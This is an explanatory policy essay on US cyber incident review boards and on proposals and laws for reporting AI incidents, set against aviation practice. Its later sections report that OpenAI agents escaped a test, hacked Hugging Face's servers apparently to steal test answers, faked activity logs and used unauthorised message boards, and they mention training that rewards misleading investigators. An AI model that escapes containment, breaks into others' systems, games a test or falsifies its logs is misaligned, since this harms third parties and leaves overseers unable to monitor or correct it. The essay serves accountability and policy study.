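
Log4j is a free program, maintained by volunteers, that records what other software is doing. Developers had built it into products all over the world. In late 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that an attacker could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a particular line of text. The volunteers published a fix in December, but many organisations did not know which of their systems contained Log4j.

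In its July 2022 report, the board described the Log4j flaw as endemic and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It had consulted about 80 organisations and knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. One cabinet department had nevertheless spent 33,000 hours on its response. The board made 19 recommendations, including that organisations keep better inventories of their software and that government and industry spend more on securing free software.

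The report gave officials an agreed account of a confusing event when vendors and agencies each knew only their own part of it. Its effects are harder to identify, because much of its advice was already standard among security specialists and the government was promoting software inventories before the board met. The case was also easy for a board without subpoena power. The flaw was in a volunteer project's software, and the companies that used it were victims, so none of them had much to hide.

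The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who had broken into companies such as Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and Uber. They used little advanced technology. One of their methods was SIM swapping, in which a hacker persuades or bribes a phone company's employee to move a victim's number to the hacker's phone, which then receives any login codes sent to the victim by text message. The board recommended that companies stop relying on such codes, and that the federal regulators of telecommunications and consumer protection hold phone companies to stricter standards.

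In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission required mobile carriers to check a customer's identity more securely before moving a phone number. It had proposed such rules in 2021, so the board at most added pressure. The finding was still useful because the board had traced break-ins at many companies to a weakness in a different industry. A company investigating its own breach could have seen that an employee's number had been stolen, but it could not have made the phone company change its procedures.

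### The Microsoft report

The board's third review dealt with mistakes by one company, Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email in its Exchange Online service, including Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's. They reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The hackers' method explains why the board blamed Microsoft and not its customers. When someone logs in to an online mailbox, the provider issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server opens the mailbox if the signature is valid. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for government mail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made the servers accept it. The hackers could therefore forge a token for a senior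 official's mailbox without knowing the password, and the official could not have prevented it.

The board concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and had succeeded because of a "cascade" of errors by Microsoft. The company had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after a manual replacement caused an outage in 2021, and it had no automatic system to warn staff that an old key was still active. Other cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked. The board also judged that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

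The State Department, rather than Microsoft, discovered the break-in, using detailed access logs that it paid extra for. Customers on cheaper plans had no such logs, so they could not have found the same signs. One of the board's 25 recommendations was that cloud companies provide essential security logs by default, at no additional charge. Microsoft had agreed in July 2023, under pressure from CISA, to give more customers access to such logs. Aviation regulators solved the equivalent problem by requiring operators to install recorders in every airliner at their own expense.

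Nobody discovered how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation that the key had probably leaked into a file saved when a system crashed. It later found no evidence that such a file had contained the key, but didn't correct the explanation until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. This is the best evidence in the CSRB's history for an outside investigator, because Microsoft's customers had relied for months on an account that the company knew to be doubtful, and none of them had the access to challenge it.

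It also supports Rosenzweig's warning about uncertain causes, though the uncertainty did less damage than he might have expected. The board could not say how the key was stolen, but it could show that Microsoft should have retired the key years earlier and that Microsoft's servers should have rejected it. Microsoft could fix both faults without knowing how the theft happened.

In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. The report was one of several pressures on the company. Microsoft had started a company-wide security programme before the report came out, and a second intrusion, in which Russian hackers read its executives' email, had embarrassed it in January 2024. Still, this is the clearest case of a company making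 changes after a critical CSRB review.

### Dismissal in the middle of an investigation

By the end of 2024 the board was working on its fourth case, the Salt Typhoon intrusions, in which hackers linked to China had entered American telephone networks. The board did not finish the review. When President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, DHS dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's other advisory committees, and described this as a way to save money. Senator Mark Warner and three other Democrats wrote in May that the review "was effectively terminated on January 20, 2025". According to Hanson, the seats were still empty in November 2026.

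The inquiry ended without anyone having to repeal a law or win a vote. The NTSB is better protected. Trump removed its vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, but the agency carried on because Congress had given it the duty to investigate, a budget and a permanent staff. The CSRB had only part-time members and borrowed staff, and its work stopped when the members left.

The board's vacancy mattered in November 2026, when several computer systems failed. On 12 November Microsoft's email service broke down, and at the worst point more than 80 per cent of the affected servers stopped responding. The next afternoon, a problem in the FAA's data network spread to 17 of its 22 en-route air traffic control centres, and the government halted departures nationwide. A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. Officials did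 not attribute any of these failures to hackers.

Each organisation explained its own failure. Microsoft blamed a defect it had introduced in July, combined with a surge in traffic while nearly 14 per cent of its capacity was offline for another reason. The FAA began investigating with L3Harris, the contractor that had been installing a new router at one of the two suspected sites. If an airliner had crashed for the same reason, the NTSB would have led the inquiry, with the FAA only a party to it.

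Warner suggested that the common cause was a rush to patch security flaws, which AI was exposing faster than computer systems could absorb the changes. The organisations' own explanations fit this only loosely. The National Security Agency, for example, cited routine maintenance. Testing Warner's idea would require comparing the internal records of all four organisations, and no federal agency has published such a comparison. The CSRB might not have done so either. Hanson points out that none of its three completed reviews examined an accidental outage, though its charter allowed it to.

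### Conflicts of interest and the defence of the board

Earlier in 2025 Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked DHS to examine the Cyber Safety Review Board's structure before appointing new members. He warned that "there is currently no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest". The concern was reasonable, because the people who understand cloud computing or telephone networks mostly work for the companies that run them or for those companies' competitors. Verizon, which had an employee among the board's first members, was later one of Salt Typhoon's victims, and Google competes directly with Microsoft for government customers.

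In the Microsoft review, board members with conflicts of interest stood aside. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, served as acting deputy chair in place of Google's Adkins. Recusal protects a single review from bias, but it removes some of the best-informed people from the cases where their knowledge would help most. A permanent technical staff like the NTSB's would be a better solution, though an expensive one. RAND's 2000 warning about the NTSB's shortages applies even more to a board that had no such staff.

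The Microsoft report is the main argument against the concern that a board with industry members would protect its own industry. Although the board had no power to compel evidence, it concluded that the security culture at Microsoft, one of the government's largest suppliers, had failed. Microsoft accepted the finding.

But the Microsoft review is a single case, and an unusually favourable one. The victims included a cabinet secretary and the State Department, so the officials who controlled the board's agenda wanted an answer. Microsoft sold software to most of the federal government and would have found it hard to refuse to cooperate. A company with few government contracts, or one whose records would expose it to large lawsuits, would have had more reason to refuse. The board also never completed a review centred on a federal agency's own mistakes.

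Subpoena power would have solved only part of the CSRB's problem, because investigators must know what to ask for, as the NTSB found with Boeing's fuel-tank study. The CSRB at least knew about Microsoft's published explanation, and its persistent questioning got the company to correct it.

### The ROOT CAUSE Act

On 17 November 2026, days after the outages, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. According to Hanson, the bill's official title describes a new National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA that would look for the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to avoid a repeat. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the bill alongside proposals for safeguards on the government's own AI agents and for closer coordination between CISA and technology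 providers.

The bill would fix the weakness that ended the CSRB. Silvers, the old board's chairman, describes it as legislation to "mandate these reviews by law", so a homeland security secretary could not cancel them to save money. An administration could still leave seats empty or underfund the board, but it would then be neglecting a statutory duty, and Congress or a court could demand an explanation.

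Placing the board within CISA would keep one of the old weaknesses, because CISA needs the goodwill of the companies and agencies it advises on security, and the board's findings might embarrass them or CISA itself. A rival bill from Senator Ed Markey would instead set up an independent board with subpoena power (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

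The CSRB's record suggests four further requirements for any successor. The board should be able to open a case without a political appointee's permission, or another attack like SolarWinds could go unexamined. Companies should have to produce records on demand, and in return should get the protection from lawsuits that Rosenzweig wanted. No member's employer should have a stake in the outcome. And the law should require the board to publish its findings, apart from details that would help an attacker, because much of the Microsoft report's effect came from embarrassing the company.

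A board for AI also needs to cover a wider range of incidents than the CSRB did. An AI agent that breaks into a company's servers could count as a significant cyber incident under the 2016 definition if the harm were large enough. But a chatbot that gives thousands of people dangerous medical advice would not, because the network would be working as intended.

Both bills went to committee, and they must start again if Congress does not pass them before its session ends on 3 January 2027. Silvers has said many in the field are looking to the new Congress to take up the Luttrell and Torres plan.

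## Reporting AI incidents and near misses as pilots do

An accident board can investigate only the failures it hears about. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the only people who know may be employees of the company that ran the test. Aviation has the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for errors that don't cause a crash, and since 2024 several groups have asked the US government for a similar system for AI.

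Until then, the main common record is the AI Incident Database. Its incident numbers had reached 1,697 by September 2026, about three times the total three years earlier. The latest entries came largely from newspapers, local television and a prosecutor's press release. In one, a medical transcription program added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's record. In two others, American police officers used licence-plate readers to track women, and the software seems to have worked as intended. Near misses seldom make the news, so a database that relies on news reports will contain few of them.

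### What nine industries suggest

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for guidance in nine American industries that already report their failures: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They picked industries with robust reporting from earlier articles, built a framework from the literature, and used it to classify selected reporting systems. They did not weigh costs against benefits, and they left out industries with weak reporting, so the study is a guide to designing a reporting system and offers little evidence on whether AI needs one.

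The framework has seven dimensions:

- the policy goal, which is either to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable for them;
- who sends the reports and who receives them;
- the type of incident, which may concern safety, security or people's rights;
- how far the danger has developed;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does with a report, from sharing it to taking regulatory action.

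The fourth dimension ranges from a hazard, through a "situation" and a near miss, to actual harm. A flaw in the software that isolates a test is a hazard. Running a capable agent behind that software creates a situation, and it becomes a near miss if the agent gets out but does no damage. Most of the events an industry can learn from cause no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm.

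Their most useful conclusion is that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them for it, so a country that wants both probably needs two systems. Lawmakers who want accountability usually make reporting compulsory, limit it to serious harm and send the reports to a regulator. Reporting meant for learning is more often voluntary and goes to a body with no power to punish.

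Compulsory reporting to an enforcer can also do some good by itself. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 finding that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent under laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Perhaps companies took more care because they knew they would have to report breaches.

Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard of voluntary reporting. They say it succeeded because the use of reports in enforcement is limited, because NASA, which runs it, is separate from the regulator, and because the FAA involved the industry early in the design. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS in its Confidential Close Call Reporting System and even had NASA run it, but only 23 of some 800 American railroads took part, and some of those withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

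A neutral host is not enough if companies can keep their workers from taking part. Any pilot can send NASA a form, but rail workers could use their reporting system only if their railroad had agreed to join. An AI incident reporting system that only companies could join would have the same weakness.

Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would willingly join an incident reporting programme. Competition discourages them from sharing what they know, and they have been reluctant to disclose even basic facts about their models and training data. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on partnerships with unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. The FAA also works very closely with airlines on these programmes, and a similar relationship between an AI regulator and a few rich companies might lead the regulator to serve the companies' interests.

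### Two requests for a federal system

In June 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington, published *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub for AI incidents. Companies, researchers and the public could use the hub to report harms, dangerous capabilities and situations likely to cause harm. The paper estimated that it would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

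The plan's comparison with aviation mainly concerns who would receive the reports. Croxton and colleagues chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and does not enforce rules, as a neutral party like NASA. Reporters could give their names only to the hub's staff. In return, they might get earlier or fuller access to the collected data, but they would lose that privilege if they refused to let others see a redacted version of their report.

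That is a much weaker inducement than the FAA's. A pilot who reports to NASA may avoid a suspension, whereas a company that reported to NIST would get information about other companies' failures and give rivals some information about its own. The hub might also pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. Croxton and colleagues wanted whistleblower protection for employees and steps to "minimize retribution" against organisations that had come forward. Although NIST would have been as neutral as NASA, they proposed no rule like the FAA's against using a report in enforcement, which is what makes NASA's neutrality valuable.

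In December 2025, The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called for a national database. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary. Wei and Heim found roughly the same split between compulsory and voluntary reporting in other industries. The plan is simpler than the three channels that Dixon and Frase had proposed at CSET.

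Caroline Jeanmarie, who directs the group's work on American policy, said the government usually learns of AI failures from the press, but "aviation doesn't work that way". Her comparison with the FAA is fair for serious accidents, which airlines must report. It works less well for near misses, because aviation staff report those voluntarily and have an incentive to do so that her plan, as described, lacks.

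Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objected that reports could lead to lawsuits, and that a broad duty to report might produce a lot of paperwork of little use. He preferred a narrower focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. Jeanmarie replied that reporting reduces legal risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring, learned from incidents and made improvements can show a court that it acted reasonably. That is true if the company fixed the problem, but if it reported a fault, left it in place and then hurt someone, the report would be strong evidence against it. Thierer's worry is reasonable, because companies cannot know in advance which of these situations they will be in.

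Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, made another argument for government records. He told Bloomberg Government that customers trust aviation because the government "knows on a per mile basis how safe it is to fly". A per-mile rate requires a full count of accidents and a measure of how much people fly. ASRS supplies neither, since its reporters choose what to send. An AI accident rate would need the compulsory half of The Future Society's plan and usage figures that developers hold.

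### The duties now in law

Congress has not created either system. Wei and Heim report that by November 2025 only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI. New York and Illinois have since followed California, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Trust but Verify*, describes California's law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before writing stricter rules, which makes the threshold for a report very important.

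California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
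- a catastrophic risk comes true and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or evades human control.

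The law's only provision for near misses covers deception of the developer, which can trigger a report even when nobody has been hurt. Lawmakers had considered a wider duty to report, but amendments listed in a California State Assembly analysis limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The fine applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although smaller frontier developers must also report.

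New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same four triggers, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents, but legislators secured a 72-hour deadline and a duty to report suspected ones, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The 72 hours begin once a developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), so a company cannot delay its report by prolonging its own inquiry.

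The EU's AI Act requires two groups of providers to report serious incidents. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical and police software, report to national regulators. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with what the Act calls systemic risk, report to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Wei and Heim find that definition somewhat ambiguous, but they approve of Article 73 letting providers send an incomplete first report and add the details later.

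The table compares ASRS with the three laws, using Article 55 for the EU.

| | ASRS | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | EU (AI Act, Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation staff, by choice | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, by law | The same kind of developer, if its models are available in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, by law |
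| Trigger | Any hazard, error or near miss, but no protection for accidents or crimes | Death, injury or catastrophe, or a model's dangerous deception of its developer | As in California | A serious incident |
| Deadline | None, but ten days to qualify for the FAA's waiver | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code of practice |
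| Recipient | NASA, which cannot punish anyone | The state Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office, which also supervises the providers |
| Confidentiality | NASA removes names and keeps no copy of them | Exempt from public-records requests, but other agencies may see reports | Exempt from public-records requests, but the office must consider telling the attorney general | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
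| Protection from penalties | The FAA will not use the report and often waives the penalty | None for the company | None for the company | None for the company |

The American laws take little from ASRS except the practice of keeping reports confidential from the public. They are meant for accountability, so by Wei and Heim's reasoning they should bring in reports of serious cases but few candid accounts of small mistakes. New York in particular has kept enforcement close to reporting. In November 2026, its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A large developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, although the Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations (IRMI, an insurance publisher). The office that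 will read the reports is new and got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

Neither California nor New York has a close equivalent of the form pilots use to report incidents. California's SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against employees who disclose dangers, but it protects only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Late amendments narrowed who qualified, a change Winshell (2025) examined in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* for the San Francisco Public Press. New York's attorney general invites AI workers to report anonymously through a secure website, according to the local news report *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe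 or illegal development practices* (2026).

These channels are for accusing an employer of wrongdoing, whereas pilots mostly use ASRS to describe their own errors. An engineer who set up a test badly probably wouldn't think to tell the attorney general. The FAA learned in 1975 that pilots were reluctant to report their own errors to their regulator, so it handed its reporting system to NASA.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the rules

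In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an internal cybersecurity test, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack, and some faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reported. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the incident, which OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

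Snow's reading is clearly right for three of the four triggers, because there was no known death, injury or billion-dollar loss. The deception trigger is harder to dismiss, because faked logs look like an attempt to defeat a developer's monitoring, and a test of hacking skill is not obviously a test "designed to elicit" deception of the company running it. But the law also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, without specifying who decides that or how. A developer could reasonably conclude it had nothing to report, and California's officials agreed.

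Vague or narrow reporting thresholds have let companies leave incidents unreported before. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted encrypted data from the duty to report a breach, so companies kept quiet even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

The office told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. That limit is sensible for ordinary hacking, where a company is the victim, but in this breach the company's own models were the attackers, and SB 53 lists a model's escape from its developer's control as one way a catastrophe could happen. Mission Local reported that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their systems had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations, and that SB 53 had not covered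 those incidents either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Without reports, a regulator cannot tell whether companies are hiding incidents or have had none that qualify.

OpenAI later asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

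OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe but not in California. However, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief, points out that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn. By contrast, the NTSB can send investigators after an American air crash whether or not the airline agrees.

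### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, a research organisation formerly based in Oxford that studies AI policy, used the breach to argue for seven changes to state and EU rules:

1. Extend compulsory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
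4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the rest of the industry learns the lessons.

Near misses matter more for AI than the hospital figures alone suggest. The laws define catastrophe as dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage, so a government that waits for one before collecting data will start very late. But near misses are hard to define. An agent that tries a forbidden command and fails has, in a sense, nearly done something wrong, and a large developer may record such attempts constantly. Wei and Heim warn that too low a threshold leaves the recipient with too many reports of little use. A workable rule might require a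 report whenever a model gets past a control meant to contain it, even if it does no damage. That would cover the Hugging Face breach but not each blocked command.

GovAI would make near-miss reporting compulsory, while The Future Society would leave it voluntary, as aviation does. Aviation can rely on voluntary reports because it has a huge number of potential reporters and needs to hear from only some. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so if one stays silent, a large part of the evidence is missing. GovAI therefore has the better case for serious near misses, though a voluntary channel is probably enough for minor ones.

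The recommendation on internal use addresses a gap in California's SB 53. The law does cover a developer's own use of its models. The state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use, and large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. But because of the harm thresholds and the exception for certain tests, developers don't have to report most of what is likely to go wrong inside a laboratory. A similar aviation rule would require a report when an airliner in service crashed, but not when a prototype flew out of its test range and landed safely.

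Tracing agents and preserving data both help later investigations. A company in Hugging Face's position can see strange activity on its servers without knowing whose agents are behind it. If the developer has deleted its logs, nobody can reconstruct what the agents did.

### Safe harbour for companies

The dispute over safe harbour is about whether a promise that works for pilots would also work for corporations. Supporters point out that people and companies commonly give fear of liability as a reason for not reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Fear of lawsuits can also reduce the evidence available, because a company that expects a court to read its records has reason to keep fewer of them.

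*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit before joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The government could then withhold the deposit from a company that enjoyed the protection but reported nothing of value.

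The first argument against giving AI companies similar protection is that the beneficiaries would be different. ASRS protects a pilot who may lose a licence and a livelihood over an honest mistake. AI reports come from a few companies, most of them very rich, whose mistakes may injure people with no part in the business. If a report shielded a company from Hugging Face's claims, the victim would bear the loss so that the public could learn from the incident. ASRS has never offered that kind of shield, because it limits only what the FAA can do to a pilot and leaves a passenger free to sue the airline. It also doesn't cover crimes, and breaking into another company's servers would normally be a crime if a person did it.

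Removing names from reports would also protect AI companies much less than it protects pilots. When NASA removes a name, thousands of pilots could have sent the report. There are so few frontier developers that a reader who knows the field could often guess from the model or test described which one wrote a report. Companies also worry about trade secrets, which immunity from penalties would not protect. Secrecy rules can protect them, and both American laws already exempt incident reports from public-records requests.

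Safe harbour might not make companies candid either. The rail system offered confidentiality, but few companies joined. Firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they had implemented or used the agreement. Competition may discourage companies from sharing information even when they face no legal risk.

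Near misses are the best place to begin protecting companies that report incidents. Nobody has been harmed, so no victim loses a claim, and Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses should not be punished. Officials could promise not to use a prompt report, or anything derived from it, to penalise the company. The promise would lapse if the company reported late or left out important facts. For incidents that do cause harm, the better model is the rule that keeps the NTSB's conclusions, but not its facts, out of damages suits. GovAI's suggestion of a trial scheme is prudent because nobody has yet shown that AI companies would respond to such a promise.

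Individual engineers need another kind of protection. They have no licence for a government to suspend, so immunity from a regulator would do little for them. They risk losing their jobs and perhaps being sued for revealing a secret. A law that forbade employers to punish good-faith reports of mistakes would therefore come closer to what ASRS does for pilots than a copy of the FAA's waiver would.

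### Incidents beyond the frontier developers

All these rules depend on the developer knowing when its model goes wrong. A developer can reasonably be expected to know this while the model runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it may never see what users do with the model. DWT notes that the RAISE Act does not cover businesses that only use, host or build on models developed by others. A hospital whose AI agent deletes patient records therefore has no duty to report it under the Act, and the developer may not know about it.

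Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this leaves out some of the most worrying cases. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices. Such an attack need not involve a frontier developer. Matias and Zhang consider the experiment more alarming than the OpenAI breach, which is debatable, since the agents at OpenAI broke into a real company. But they are right that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to the danger of an agent built on it. They would look at how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it can use and where people deploy it.

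They want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the business that runs the agent. They also warn that the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and propose less burdensome ways to report and stronger rules on conflicts of interest. They argue that some training methods reward a model for misleading testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Aviation has no parallel to this problem, because a pilot may shade the truth but nobody expects an aircraft to mislead investigators.

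Aviation offers some support for collecting reports from a wider range of sources. In the longer version of their study, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary FAA reporting programmes for different groups, including pilots, dispatchers, mechanics and cabin crew. They also cite an estimate that the FAA learns of 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Pesticide reporting is perhaps a closer match for AI, because the harm may appear far from the manufacturer, and farm workers, doctors and poison control centres all help to report it.

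Having more reporting channels can also cause confusion. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. The Food and Drug Administration avoids part of this problem with a single system, MedWatch, that has different forms for different kinds of reporter. An AI equivalent could take a short form from a patient and a technical one from a developer, and store both together.

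California and New York have made a small start by requiring their offices to accept reports from the public. The offices must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and both must concern a critical safety incident. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would spare each state from building its own channel, though the platform could carry only incidents that someone had reported.

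## The 2026 Hugging Face investigation compared with a crash investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry, although no law obliged it to. The investigators published enough about the conditions they worked under for a close comparison with the NTSB.

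### The terms of the inquiry

Two of the three investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, work for METR, a non-profit organisation that tests whether frontier models could cause catastrophes. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, and worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, 16 days after the last serious attack on Hugging Face, and published their findings on 26 August. OpenAI had promised that they could describe the scope and terms of their work, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) does so at length.

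The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI asked for, was whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. It also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

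OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The transcripts supported the end date, but checking the start date was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI had told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either claim.

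The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they asked how the company had assembled its data and pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice, for a total of six days. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, each a log of one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

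The investigators took no fee, but they accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the description of the terms. It also commented on the drafts, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. They stated at the top of the published report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the text noted it. This is a useful safeguard because they could have worded the statement differently if OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let them mention it, though readers still have to trust their judgement of what was important.

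### Who did what, compared with the NTSB

An NTSB investigation begins when the board decides to send people to the scene, whether or not the airline wants them there. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI decided there would be an inquiry and agreed to the investigators. They were well qualified, but METR had also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, before its release, and had published a summary of that evaluation on 26 June, about two weeks before the attack. METR cannot approve or block a model, so its conflict of interest is milder than the one that led Congress to take the NTSB out of the Transportation Department. An investigator might still be slow to ask whether colleagues had missed a warning sign, and none of the inquiry's seven questions required asking this.

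A government investigator would also have had to settle which agency was in charge of the investigation. When a crash looks like a crime, the NTSB hands the lead to the FBI or local police. OpenAI's agents broke into a company's servers without anyone telling them to, so a law on AI incidents would need to specify which agency leads when software does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

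OpenAI secured the evidence itself. It copied the agents' message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It also deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, an unreleased research model, and said that its own researchers could not use it. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators never examined the model that had done most of the damage. They also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. They asked for data, and OpenAI provided it on several occasions.

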